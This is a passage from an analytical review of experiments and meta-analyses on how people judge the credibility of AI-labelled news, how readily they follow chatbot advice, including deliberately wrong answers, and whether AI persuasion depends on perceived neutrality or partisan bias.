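Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, combined the results of 12 studies and found no difference in credibility between automated and human-written news. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, reviewed 30 experiments and found that machine authorship slightly lowered credibility but had no overall effect on how people evaluated the news. More recently, Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 effect sizes from 31 studies and found that an AI label slightly lowered the credibility of both the source and the message. The two later analyses probably share many experiments, so they are not independent confirmations.

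In Waddell's experiment, readers rated an article's credibility on average at 5.24 out of 7 under a human byline and 5.04 under an algorithm's. The standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary between people, was 1.35, so the gap was 0.15 standard deviations. By convention, a small effect is about 0.2. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the human byline would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm's about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the byline made no difference.

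The penalty appeared only among readers whom Waddell had told about the author in advance. Since they made up about half the sample, their penalty must have been roughly 0.4 points. The credibility score was an average of three ratings, and the byline affected each rating very differently.

| Rating | Human byline | Algorithm byline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.13 | 5.03 | 0.10 |
| Authentic | 5.07 | 4.64 | 0.43 |
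| Believable | 5.52 | 5.44 | 0.08 |
| Average of the three | 5.24 | 5.04 | 0.20 |

Authenticity accounts for about 70 per cent of the overall gap and was the only one of the three ratings to differ by a statistically significant amount. A reader may call an algorithm's article inauthentic just because no person wrote it, while still believing its figures. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), however, tested a probability sample of UK adults rather than volunteers from an online panel, and found that readers also thought a text was less accurate when it carried an AI label than when it had no label.

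Other recent experiments found little or no difference between sources. *Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026) found that people rated AI-labelled and human-labelled items mostly equally, but rated human-labelled social media posts slightly higher. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short fiction.

These results don't necessarily contradict the meta-analyses. In *Know Your Author*, stories with a human label averaged 4.72 on the overall index and those with an AI label averaged 4.52. The gap of 0.14 standard deviations is almost the same as the gap Waddell found to be significant. But *Know Your Author* had only about 250 readers, divided among three groups. An experiment would need about 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small. Fiction is also a weak test of truthfulness, because readers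 don't expect the story to be true.

### Do favourable and unfavourable beliefs cancel out?

One explanation for such small averages is that people's positive and negative heuristics about machines offset each other. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that this is why participants in the experiment by Liao and colleagues trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. The readers in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* also seem to have held both heuristics, since they saw AI journalists as less biased but trusted them less.

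This explanation is almost too flexible, since it can account for higher, lower or unchanged credibility, depending on which belief is stronger. Even when researchers measure the two beliefs separately, an average difference near zero could mean that each reader holds both beliefs about equally, or that some readers hold mostly the favourable belief and others mostly the unfavourable one.

### How much depends on the task?

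Before chatbots were common, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, compared how often people clicked on online adverts for advice from an algorithm or a human. For financial advice, 1.6 per cent clicked on the algorithm's advert and 1.8 per cent on the human's. For dating advice, the figures were 0.5 and 2.1 per cent. Clicks are real behaviour, but they show interest in the advice rather than belief in it.

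Finance and dating differ in many ways, so another of their experiments kept the task the same and changed its description. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, while others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. On the researchers' scale, reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the numerical description and 0.22 with the emotional one. The gap nearly disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) among participants who had read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions. People's beliefs about what the task required and whether an algorithm could do it therefore affected their reliance.

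A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants found a similar pattern, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). People tended to prefer AI for tasks like predicting a product's sales, where AI seemed more capable than humans and no one needed to be treated as an individual. When either condition was not met, people tended to prefer humans. A group of coders rated the tasks on both conditions, so the analysis shows which tasks go with a preference for AI, but not how individual participants reasoned.

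If the need for judgement explains the news penalty, the penalty should be larger for stories about politics than for weather reports. The evidence is mixed. Wang and Huang found that machine authorship lowered evaluations more for socio-political news than for environmental news. Kim and colleagues found a trend in the expected direction for value-laden topics, but it was not statistically significant. Waddell added political claims to plain weather and stock market reports and found that they did not change the byline's effect. Park and Molla found a credibility penalty in every area of news they tested. Readers may think of reporting as a human job whatever the subject.

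The meta-analyses also conflict on how a text's real author changes the effect. Wang and Huang found a more negative effect on evaluations when a machine had written the text, while Kim and colleagues found a larger credibility penalty when a human had. Both could be right, because evaluations and credibility are different outcomes. But experiments with machine-written text may also differ from those with human-written text in age, topic and quality of writing. For example, a basketball report from an old template and an essay from a recent language model would both count as machine-written.

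### Doubt about ability or dislike of machines?

People may mark down an AI's work because they think it is less able, or because they would rather have a human do it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates these reasons in a mathematical model. A reader starts with a belief about how good each source usually is, *h* for humans and *a* for AI, and then judges the particular answer by reading it. If a human's answer and an AI's answer look equally good, the reader will still expect their quality to differ by

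(*h* − *a*) × *p* / (*p* + *r*).

Here *p* is how precise the reader's prior belief is, and *r* is how precisely the reader can judge the answer itself. If *h* is one point higher than *a*, the expected difference is half a point when *p* and *r* are equal, and a quarter of a point when *r* is three times *p*. Doubts about ability therefore matter less to readers who can judge the answer for themselves. Dislike of AI is a fixed deduction in the model, so its effect is the same however well readers can judge the answer.

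In Antoniou's experiment, participants judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, after learning that either economists or AI chatbots had written them. They did not systematically favour the economists. Antoniou suggests that participants thought the two sources equally able and had no preference for human answers.

### Do people who distrust other people favour machines?

In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar studied which people trust machines more. According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, they showed 676 Americans a social media post and told them whether an AI, a human or both had decided if it was hate speech or a sign of suicidal thoughts. People who distrusted others were more likely to trust the AI's decision, apparently because they thought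 machines were accurate and free from ideology. Conservatives also tended to trust the AI more. Experienced technology users trusted it less because they thought machines missed the nuances of language.

A small study of advice found a similar pattern. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations and asked them to choose between advice from an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. The students chose an adult 35 per cent of the time and AI 28 per cent. They favoured AI on factual questions and people on social and moral ones. Students with less trust in the human advisers chose AI more often, which the researchers interpret as trust moving from people to machines. But because the students had to choose someone, a student who distrusts priests and peers will choose AI more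 often even without trusting it more than other students do.

Distrust of institutions seems to have the opposite effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that people with little confidence in national institutions tend to be sceptical of AI too. Both findings could be true if people sometimes see AI as an alternative to biased individuals and sometimes as a tool of powerful organisations. Many people also seem to separate a chatbot from its maker. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that survey respondents trusted their chatbots but not the companies that produce them. About 12 per cent more people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests than trusted faith or community leaders.

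### Does the comparison matter?

An AI source may do badly against a trusted newspaper and much better against a distrusted one. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,011 Americans pairs of news posts and randomly varied the outlet, author, topic and political slant. Half chose the post they found more trustworthy in each pair, and the others chose the one they would rather read.

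Participants picked a post as more trustworthy 64 per cent of the time when it came from an outlet that shared their politics, 41 per cent when it came from "AI News", and 40 per cent when it came from an outlet on the other side. They had to choose one post from each pair, so the average was 50 per cent and the figures don't measure how many people trust AI news. Still, AI had no advantage even over the outlets people distrusted most. Some of the penalty may have been for an unfamiliar name, since "AI News" was invented for the study. But participants were also 11 percentage points more likely to pick a post as trustworthy when its named author was a human rather than AI.

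People may find AI more credible when they want an answer to a question. In a study by Behm‐Morawitz, Warner and Riles, 551 Americans seeking clarification on a politicised issue found AI search summaries and ChatGPT answers more credible than a news article by a human. This is the reverse of the usual result for news, but the formats also differed. A direct answer may have seemed more credible because it addressed the question, regardless of who wrote it.

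Readers who see an AI label on a news story learn that a machine did a job they expected a journalist to do. Chatbot users have chosen the machine, often because they found it useful before, so they are likely to trust it more from the start. In a survey of 115 people, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that frequent users trusted it more, while those with more technical understanding were more cautious. Respondents trusted it to summarise, write code and find information, but not to cite references. News experiments that assign a byline at random are therefore weak evidence of how much people trust a chatbot they have chosen for a task they think it does well.

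### What can an average penalty hide?

Suppose an AI label raises an article's credibility by one point for 30 per cent of readers and lowers it by 0.7 points for the rest. The average falls by 0.19 points, about as much as in Waddell's experiment, even though the label makes the article much more credible to nearly a third of readers.

The spread of ratings can help reveal such a group. If people's reactions to the label were unrelated to their other reasons for believing the article, the label in this example would increase the standard deviation from 1.35 to about 1.56. In *Know Your Author*, the standard deviation was 1.28 for human-labelled stories and 1.54 for AI-labelled ones. With only about 85 readers in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but other researchers could easily check for a similar one in data they already have.

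Attempts to identify these readers by their general attitudes have had mixed results. In the study by Zoizner and colleagues, participants who trusted AI in general still rated AI news as poorly as news from the other side. Ptaszek and Metzger found that earlier attitudes to AI did not affect credibility. *Can Professional or AI Fact-Checking Protect Trust in Journalism?* (2026) found no advantage for a fact-check attributed to AI, even among people who strongly believed in the machine heuristic. But Jung and colleagues found a difference between sources among strong believers.

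Experiments that use one accurate article can't show whether people who favour AI also trust it too much, because that depends on how often the AI is right about the subject. To find out, researchers would need to give the same people right and wrong answers on several kinds of question, and compare a chatbot with the source each person would otherwise have used, such as a search engine, a doctor or a friend.

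## Do these beliefs predict uncritical reliance?

Believing that machines are objective or intelligent does little harm to someone who still checks the answers. To show that such a belief leads to uncritical reliance, researchers need to know who holds it and see what those people do with wrong answers. Many studies do only one of these, because some infer the belief from the behaviour it is meant to explain and others ask people to rate an answer rather than use it. Only a few try to change the belief, which is the surest way to test whether it causes uncritical reliance.

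A belief can make people rely on a chatbot more without making their reliance worse. If the chatbot is usually right, even someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones does better by accepting more of its answers. The belief does harm if it makes people less able to tell the difference, or if the chatbot is usually wrong on the subject. Reasonable evidence links some beliefs about AI to more reliance, though most of the effects are modest. There is much less evidence that these beliefs make people less discerning.

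### Missing a skewed training set

Sundar, who proposed the machine heuristic, was the senior author of *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 769 people. Participants looked at photographs supposedly used to train an AI to recognise emotions from faces. In one version, most of the happy faces were white and most of the sad ones were Black. In another, every face was white. An AI trained on the first set could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion.

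Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias when researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. Participants tended to notice bias only when the AI performed badly, for instance by misreading Black people's expressions but not white people's. Rogers, in *PSU study*, quotes Sundar's explanation that users "are not willing to let go of the strong machine heuristic".

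Sundar infers that participants believed machines are neutral from their failure to notice the problem, which is the failure this belief is supposed to explain. Participants may not have known how training pictures affect an AI, or may not have thought about race at all. Sundar says as much, remarking that they thought the system was simply doing its job of telling happy faces from unhappy ones. Inattention also explains why Black participants were more likely to notice the problem, particularly when Black faces were used to represent unhappiness, since people have more reason to notice when their own group looks bad. And if participants had believed firmly that machines are neutral, they should have excused the AI's poor performance too. Sundar says that many did dismiss it as a one-time failure, but the poor performance still changed people's opinions far more than the photographs did.

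To help settle this, researchers could tell half the participants that a trainee, rather than an AI, was learning to read emotions from the same photographs. If those participants missed the skew just as often, researchers would not need a belief about machines to explain it.

### Ratings of accuracy and credibility

Other researchers have measured the belief directly and compared it with ratings. In the experiment by Jung and colleagues, people who believed in the machine heuristic rated tweets as more accurate, even though some of the tweets were false. These people may have been easier to fool, or they may just have been more generous with their ratings. The results would show that the belief made people worse at judging tweets only if it was more strongly associated with higher ratings for false tweets than for true ones.

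In *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, Wischnewski and Krämer (2022) studied how people judged articles about gender-neutral language in Germany, a subject on which readers already took sides. They recruited 477 people and analysed the 394 who had an opinion on it. Each person read a short article for or against such language, credited to either a journalist or a news algorithm, although humans had written both articles. Participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable the article was, and then how strongly they agreed that work done by machines is objective, error-free, unbiased and accurate.

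Readers who agreed more strongly with these statements tended to rate the articles as more credible, especially the algorithm's. In the regression, each extra point of agreement on the seven-point scale predicted a credibility rating about 0.32 points higher for an article by the algorithm and 0.10 points higher for one by the journalist. Readers whose belief was one standard deviation above average found the algorithm about 0.17 points more credible than the journalist, while those one standard deviation below average found it about 0.40 points less credible. These differences are small, and adding the belief to the analysis raised the explained share of variation in ratings from 19 to 23 per cent.

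Whether readers agreed with the article mattered much more. When a journalist was the author, people rated an article on their own side about 1.4 points higher than one on the other side. When an algorithm was the author, the gap was roughly half as large, at 0.7 points. It shrank because readers trusted articles on their own side less when an algorithm was the author. They found articles on the other side equally credible whoever wrote them, although Wischnewski and Krämer had expected people to be more open to opposing arguments from a machine.

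Participants stated their beliefs about machines after reading the article, so enjoying an algorithm's article may have led some to rate machines more highly. The articles also argued for opinions, so the ratings can't show whether anyone accepted an error.

### Does knowing less about AI make people rely on it more?

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) quizzed people on their knowledge of AI and found that those with lower scores were generally more willing to use it. In all four groups that the researchers polled beforehand, most respondents expected the opposite. Given this finding, people who know little about AI might also seem the most likely to accept its answers uncritically.

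The size of the link varied. The reported statistics correspond to a correlation of about −.23 between quiz scores and willingness to use AI for written assignments among 234 students, and −.28 between scores and past use among 401 online workers. The correlation was −.32 among 1,006 US adults choosing between an AI and a human for five tasks, and −.07 in a survey of 1,000 people about their interest in AI products.

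In the researchers' analysis, people who knew less about AI were more interested in using it because they were more likely to find it magical and to feel awe at what it could do. They don't seem to have thought it was more accurate, since they rated it as less capable than others did. They were also more afraid of its effects on humanity. When tasks didn't seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, the relationship reversed, and people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

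Careless answering might produce part of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a quiz and give middling answers to everything else. This would make low scorers look keener on AI for tasks where attentive people strongly prefer humans, and less keen for tasks where attentive people strongly prefer AI. Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the result among students remained significant when Tully and colleagues left out those who failed an attention check.

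Being willing to use AI also doesn't mean relying on it uncritically. The students chose between five ways of using a chatbot for an assignment, and the answer that showed the second most willingness was to let it write the whole assignment but fact-check it before submitting. A student who chose that might catch more errors than one who wrote the essay alone from memory. The quizzes also combined many kinds of knowledge into a single score, so they can't show which misconceptions matter. Mishra's suspicion that people trust chatbots too much because they think the answers come from a database is still untested.

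### Attributed intelligence and advice-taking

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured both people's beliefs about ChatGPT's mind and their use of its advice. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions each about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After answering each question, participants saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. This advice actually came from people who had done the same task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for ten mental states that suggest intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten that suggest experience, such as happiness and fear.

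When ChatGPT's supposed choice conflicted with their own, participants switched 58 per cent of the time. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched more often. Among those who attributed almost no feelings to it, people who rated its intelligence one standard deviation higher (25 points on a 100-point scale) switched about eight percentage points more often. Colombatto and colleagues call the relationship strong. The evidence that it exists is strong, but eight points is modest compared with the variation between participants, whose switching rates had a standard deviation of about 37 points. People who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT switched less often, though the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased.

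People's stated trust didn't always match their behaviour. Those who thought ChatGPT might be conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of .25) but took slightly less of it (−.10). A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have suggested that belief in a conscious machine makes people more compliant, but the behavioural results were strong evidence against that.

The extra reliance probably did participants very little harm. The advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and participants' own first answers were right 62.7 per cent of the time. When two equally accurate sources disagree on a question with two options, each is right about half the time, so switching to the advice was about as likely to be right as keeping the first answer. Participants' final accuracy was 63.1 per cent. These averages suggest that participants barely distinguished right advice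 from wrong, accepting about 60 per cent of right advice and 57 per cent of wrong advice.

The experiment was also somewhat unfair to people who thought highly of ChatGPT. They had good reason to expect a system trained on a huge amount of text to know whether Germany has more people than Colombia, and they couldn't have known that the answers came from other members of the public. With a more accurate adviser, the same belief would have improved their scores.

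### Trust and wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested more directly whether people accept a chatbot's errors. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In their first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, while another 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the questions and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

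People opened the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and they count every wrong answer that people followed as a case of it.

The figure of 80 per cent overstates how many errors the chatbot caused, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Participants without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access got 31.5 per cent right when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of 14.3 points. They opened it on only 52.8 per cent of those questions, so they lost about 27 right answers for every 100 wrong chatbot answers they consulted. That loss is serious, but only a third of what the 80 per cent figure suggests.

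When the chatbot was right, access to it raised accuracy by 25.2 points, to 71.0 per cent. The chatbot was wrong half the time and people relied on it largely uncritically, but those with access still averaged about 51 per cent overall, five points more than those without. If people always consulted and followed the chatbot as they did here, access would help whenever it was right on more than about 36 per cent of the questions. Access also made people more confident (77 per cent against 65), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

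Trust in AI was strongly related to accepting its errors. The odds of following a wrong answer were 3.47 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust (95 per cent confidence interval 1.79 to 6.73). If a person with average trust followed wrong answers 80 per cent of the time, someone one standard deviation higher would follow them about 93 per cent of the time, and someone one standard deviation lower about 53 per cent of the time.

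Trusting people seem to have followed the chatbot more, whether it was right or wrong. In the second experiment, trust predicted following its answers overall, with an odds ratio of about 2.5. Shaw and Nave also measured reasoning ability with a two-minute test. Better reasoners appear to have been more selective about which answers they followed, rather than more suspicious of the chatbot in general. They were much less likely to follow wrong answers in the first experiment (an odds ratio of 0.23), but no less likely to follow the chatbot overall in the second.

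Participants rated their trust after the task, and in the first experiment nobody told them which answers had been wrong. Someone who had just adopted several of the chatbot's answers might report high trust partly to be consistent. The three trust statements also don't measure why people trusted AI. A user who thinks machines have no motive to lie could get the same score as one who has been getting good answers for two years.

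In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of timing by measuring perceptions first. They then asked 254 Americans to talk to a chatbot and flag any problematic, questionable or unfair replies. Those who found the chatbot more trustworthy at the start were less likely to flag anything. Trust may have made them overlook faults, but they may also have asked easier questions, since participants chose their own, or had a different idea of what counts as a problem.

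### What happens when researchers change the belief?

If people who think highly of AI also follow it more, a third factor could cause both. Random assignment removes this problem. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 310 people different descriptions of a mental health support chatbot before they talked to it for about half an hour. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that one group was told the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it had no motives, and another that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

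Most people accepted the reassuring descriptions. Of those told that the chatbot cared, 88 per cent believed it was empathetic, and 79 per cent of those told that it had no motives believed it was neutral. Only 44 per cent of those told that it was manipulative agreed. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its mental health advice as more effective. It therefore seems easier to persuade people that a machine has no motives than that it has bad ones, at least when its replies are polite.

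People who expected a caring chatbot may have rated it higher partly because they had better conversations with it. They wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively. The ratings therefore don't show that the caring description led people to overrate the advice. The effects were larger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, which would make sense if the more sophisticated program adapted more to what people wrote. Pataranutaporn's colleague Pattie Maes warns that such descriptions could lead people to follow incorrect advice, but the experiment measured ratings and the tone of the conversation, not whether people accepted errors.

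Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, measured whether people used an AI's answers. They made three videos, each under five minutes long. One explained how a language model generates text, one described the tasks it suits as a tool, and one presented it as a potential companion with intentions of its own. In their first study, 470 people watched one of the videos or none. Those who saw the companion video attributed more cognitive abilities to language models than the other participants did (5.00 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale) and more emotional abilities (2.15 against 1.62). But they reported less trust in the models' output than people who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

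In a follow-up study nine months later, another 604 people answered eight difficult questions with two options each, such as whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. Each question came with a reply from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong. Half of the right replies and half of the wrong ones also contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the government has banned diving there.

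The videos made almost no difference to how often people agreed with Theta. Agreement was 76.6 per cent after the companion video, 75.1 after the machine video, 74.4 after the tool video and 75.8 with no video, and these differences were not statistically significant. But people who attributed more cognitive abilities to language models agreed with Theta more often. Each additional point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.18. Attributing emotions to the models had no detectable effect.

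These two results are compatible. If the correlation reflects a causal effect, the half-point rise in attributed abilities from the companion video should increase agreement by about 1.6 percentage points. The difference between that group and the average of the others was 1.5 points, far too small to distinguish from chance with 150 people in each group. The study therefore shows that a short video is unlikely to have a large influence on reliance, but it doesn't rule out an influence of beliefs. Some messages may not change the beliefs at all. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms, and found no effect on the mental capacities people attributed to them.

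The machine video's one clear effect was that people who watched it agreed with fewer of the contradictory replies, 57 per cent compared with roughly 64 per cent in the other groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. But half the contradictory replies in this experiment reached the right conclusion, and rejecting those produced a wrong answer, so the extra vigilance was not a way to get more questions right. It would be more useful with real chatbots if their contradictory replies are wrong more often than their consistent ones.

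None of these researchers tried to convince people that a chatbot looks up its answers or speaks for its company, and then measured how many of its wrong answers they accepted. The link between those folk theories and uncritical reliance therefore remains a plausible guess.

### Effort, fluency and past success

People may also follow a chatbot because checking takes effort. Shaw and Nave tested this in two further experiments. In one, they limited some participants to 30 seconds per question. In the other, they paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each question whether they had been right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after consulting it.

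| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discernment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Payment and feedback together more than quadrupled discernment. Distrust of the chatbot alone can't explain this, although feedback did show people how often they went wrong by following it. Distrust would have made them follow its right answers less often too, but they followed them slightly more often. They must have been checking more carefully, or at least thinking harder about the questions. Because each person received both payment and feedback or neither, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

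Under the time limit, people consulted the chatbot slightly less often (50 per cent of the time against 54), perhaps because asking it also took time. Their discernment also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. If people consulted chatbots mainly to save effort, we might expect a deadline to make them do so more. Shaw and Nave's results fit better with the idea that people often don't check an answer once they have it. Even with payment and feedback, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers they consulted.

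Fluent and coherent writing can also make an answer convincing, whatever people believe about machines. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants agreed with 85 per cent of Theta's consistent replies and 62 per cent of its contradictory ones, a gap of 23 points, compared with a range of two points between the video groups. They agreed with 80 per cent of the wrong replies and 71 per cent of the right ones, a difference that could be due to chance or to misconceptions they already held. The questions were hard, so people judged the replies mainly by whether they made sense. A coherent error would have made sense to people whether they thought of the AI as a machine or as a companion.

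Past success is harder to separate from belief, because it gives people good reason both to think an AI intelligent and to follow its advice. The belief may then just reflect the user's experience. In Enock and Margetts's survey, regular users trusted chatbots more. But in the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who used chatbots more often took no more of the advice attributed to ChatGPT. Those who often used digital assistants such as Siri took more, and those who often used companion apps took less. Frequency of use is only a rough guide to past success, however, since someone can use a chatbot every day and often be disappointed.

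Even brief experience can raise trust. In the study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, people considered the chatbot more trustworthy after using it, whether or not they had found problems with it. They often didn't find the faults they expected, and they judged the chatbot largely by how useful and capable it seemed. Failing to find errors is some evidence that a chatbot is reliable, but it is weak evidence if the person wouldn't recognise an error.

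Experience can correct a mistaken belief only if people find out when a machine's answers were wrong. Colombatto and colleagues didn't tell participants whether ChatGPT's advice was correct, and those who received better advice were no more likely to take it (a correlation of .06). Participants also took no less advice in the second half of the task than in the first. People who ask a chatbot about something they can't easily check are in a similar position, and they may feel that a long run of plausible answers has been correct.

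## Does an AI persuade because people think it is neutral?

Boyd suggested that conversations with a chatbot can weaken belief in conspiracy theories partly because people think a machine isn't trying to deceive them. If so, an argument should be more persuasive when people think it comes from an AI rather than a person, and less persuasive when they suspect the AI of taking sides. Researchers have tested both ideas by giving everyone the same chatbot and varying what they were told about it. Telling people they are talking to an AI has rarely made its arguments more persuasive, but telling them it is biased against their party has made its arguments considerably less persuasive.

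### Telling people that the source is an AI

In *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel of the University of Toronto and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Participants talked to ChatGPT for up to five rounds. The researchers told some of them that their partner was ChatGPT, others that it was an expert on the topic, and others that it was a fellow participant who disagreed with them. People became less certain of their beliefs under all three descriptions, and 29 per cent switched to the accurate view. Describing the partner as an expert made it significantly more persuasive than describing it as a fellow participant, but describing it as ChatGPT did not.

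If ChatGPT persuaded people because they thought it was neutral, it should have easily outperformed a stranger who openly disagreed with them and had no special knowledge. It did not, and the ChatGPT label worked no better on people who thought AI was objective or knowledgeable. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) concludes that the content may matter more than who people think is delivering it. However, the content did not shift Republicans' beliefs about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

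*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in how much OpenAI's GPT-4o changed people's beliefs when it was introduced as an AI or as an expert, or when its style was neutral or more human-like. The researchers asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs.

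The data favoured a statistical model without the label and style over one that included them by a factor of about 518,000. The simpler model leaves out six effects: the label, the style, and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. Spread evenly, the evidence against each effect is a factor of about 9 (9⁶ is roughly 531,000), which is fairly good evidence that the label made no difference. However, the word "expert" only implied a human. In that group, 45 per cent later wrote about their partner as a person, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

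Labels on written arguments also seem to matter little. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI wrote every message, but the researchers credited it to an "expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. The messages shifted people's views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that shift by 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any real effect of the label is unlikely to be more than about a fifth of the message's own effect.

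Without a label, 31 per cent of readers already assumed that an AI had written the message, which could hide part of the AI label's effect. Comparing the AI label with the human label avoids this problem. The message was 1.04 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Calling the AI an expert may have made the message more persuasive, so a plainer label might do worse.

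The main exception is the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, in which people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among participants who knew their partner was an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants rated the supposed human 0.68 points more neutral than the AI, and each additional point of neutrality went with a further 5.65-point drop in confidence. Multiplying the two gives 3.8 points, about two thirds of the gap between the two groups. Perceived neutrality may therefore have mattered a good deal, but it favoured the supposed human over the AI. Participants gave these ratings after the debate, though, so being persuaded may have made their partner seem more neutral.

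The 5.9-point gap may also be an overestimate. Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people, about a third of the group with a supposedly human partner, because they doubted that the partner was human. If those people changed their minds only as much as participants who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would reduce the gap to about 4 points. Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. Health may matter more to people personally than most conspiracy theories do, and people may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. If they have become warier, the null results from 2024 and 2025 may already be out of date.

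### Accusing the AI of taking sides

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, attacked a chatbot's neutrality directly. They recruited Americans online in December 2025 and January 2026, and looked for people who held at least one of six economic misconceptions:

- The government should cut spending when money is short, as a household must.
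- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

For each topic, people chose between the misconception and a statement closer to the consensus of academic economists, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 to 4. In the initial pool, 93 per cent held at least one misconception. The 2,144 people in the final sample each discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, for three rounds. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions.

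| Condition | What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A waiting screen | 1.20 |
| Undirected bias | A notice that companies try to reduce bias in AI but that some remains | About 1.17 |
| Light warning | A claim that ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| Heavy warning | A similar claim, plus details linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party and a photograph of him with one of its leaders | 0.86 |

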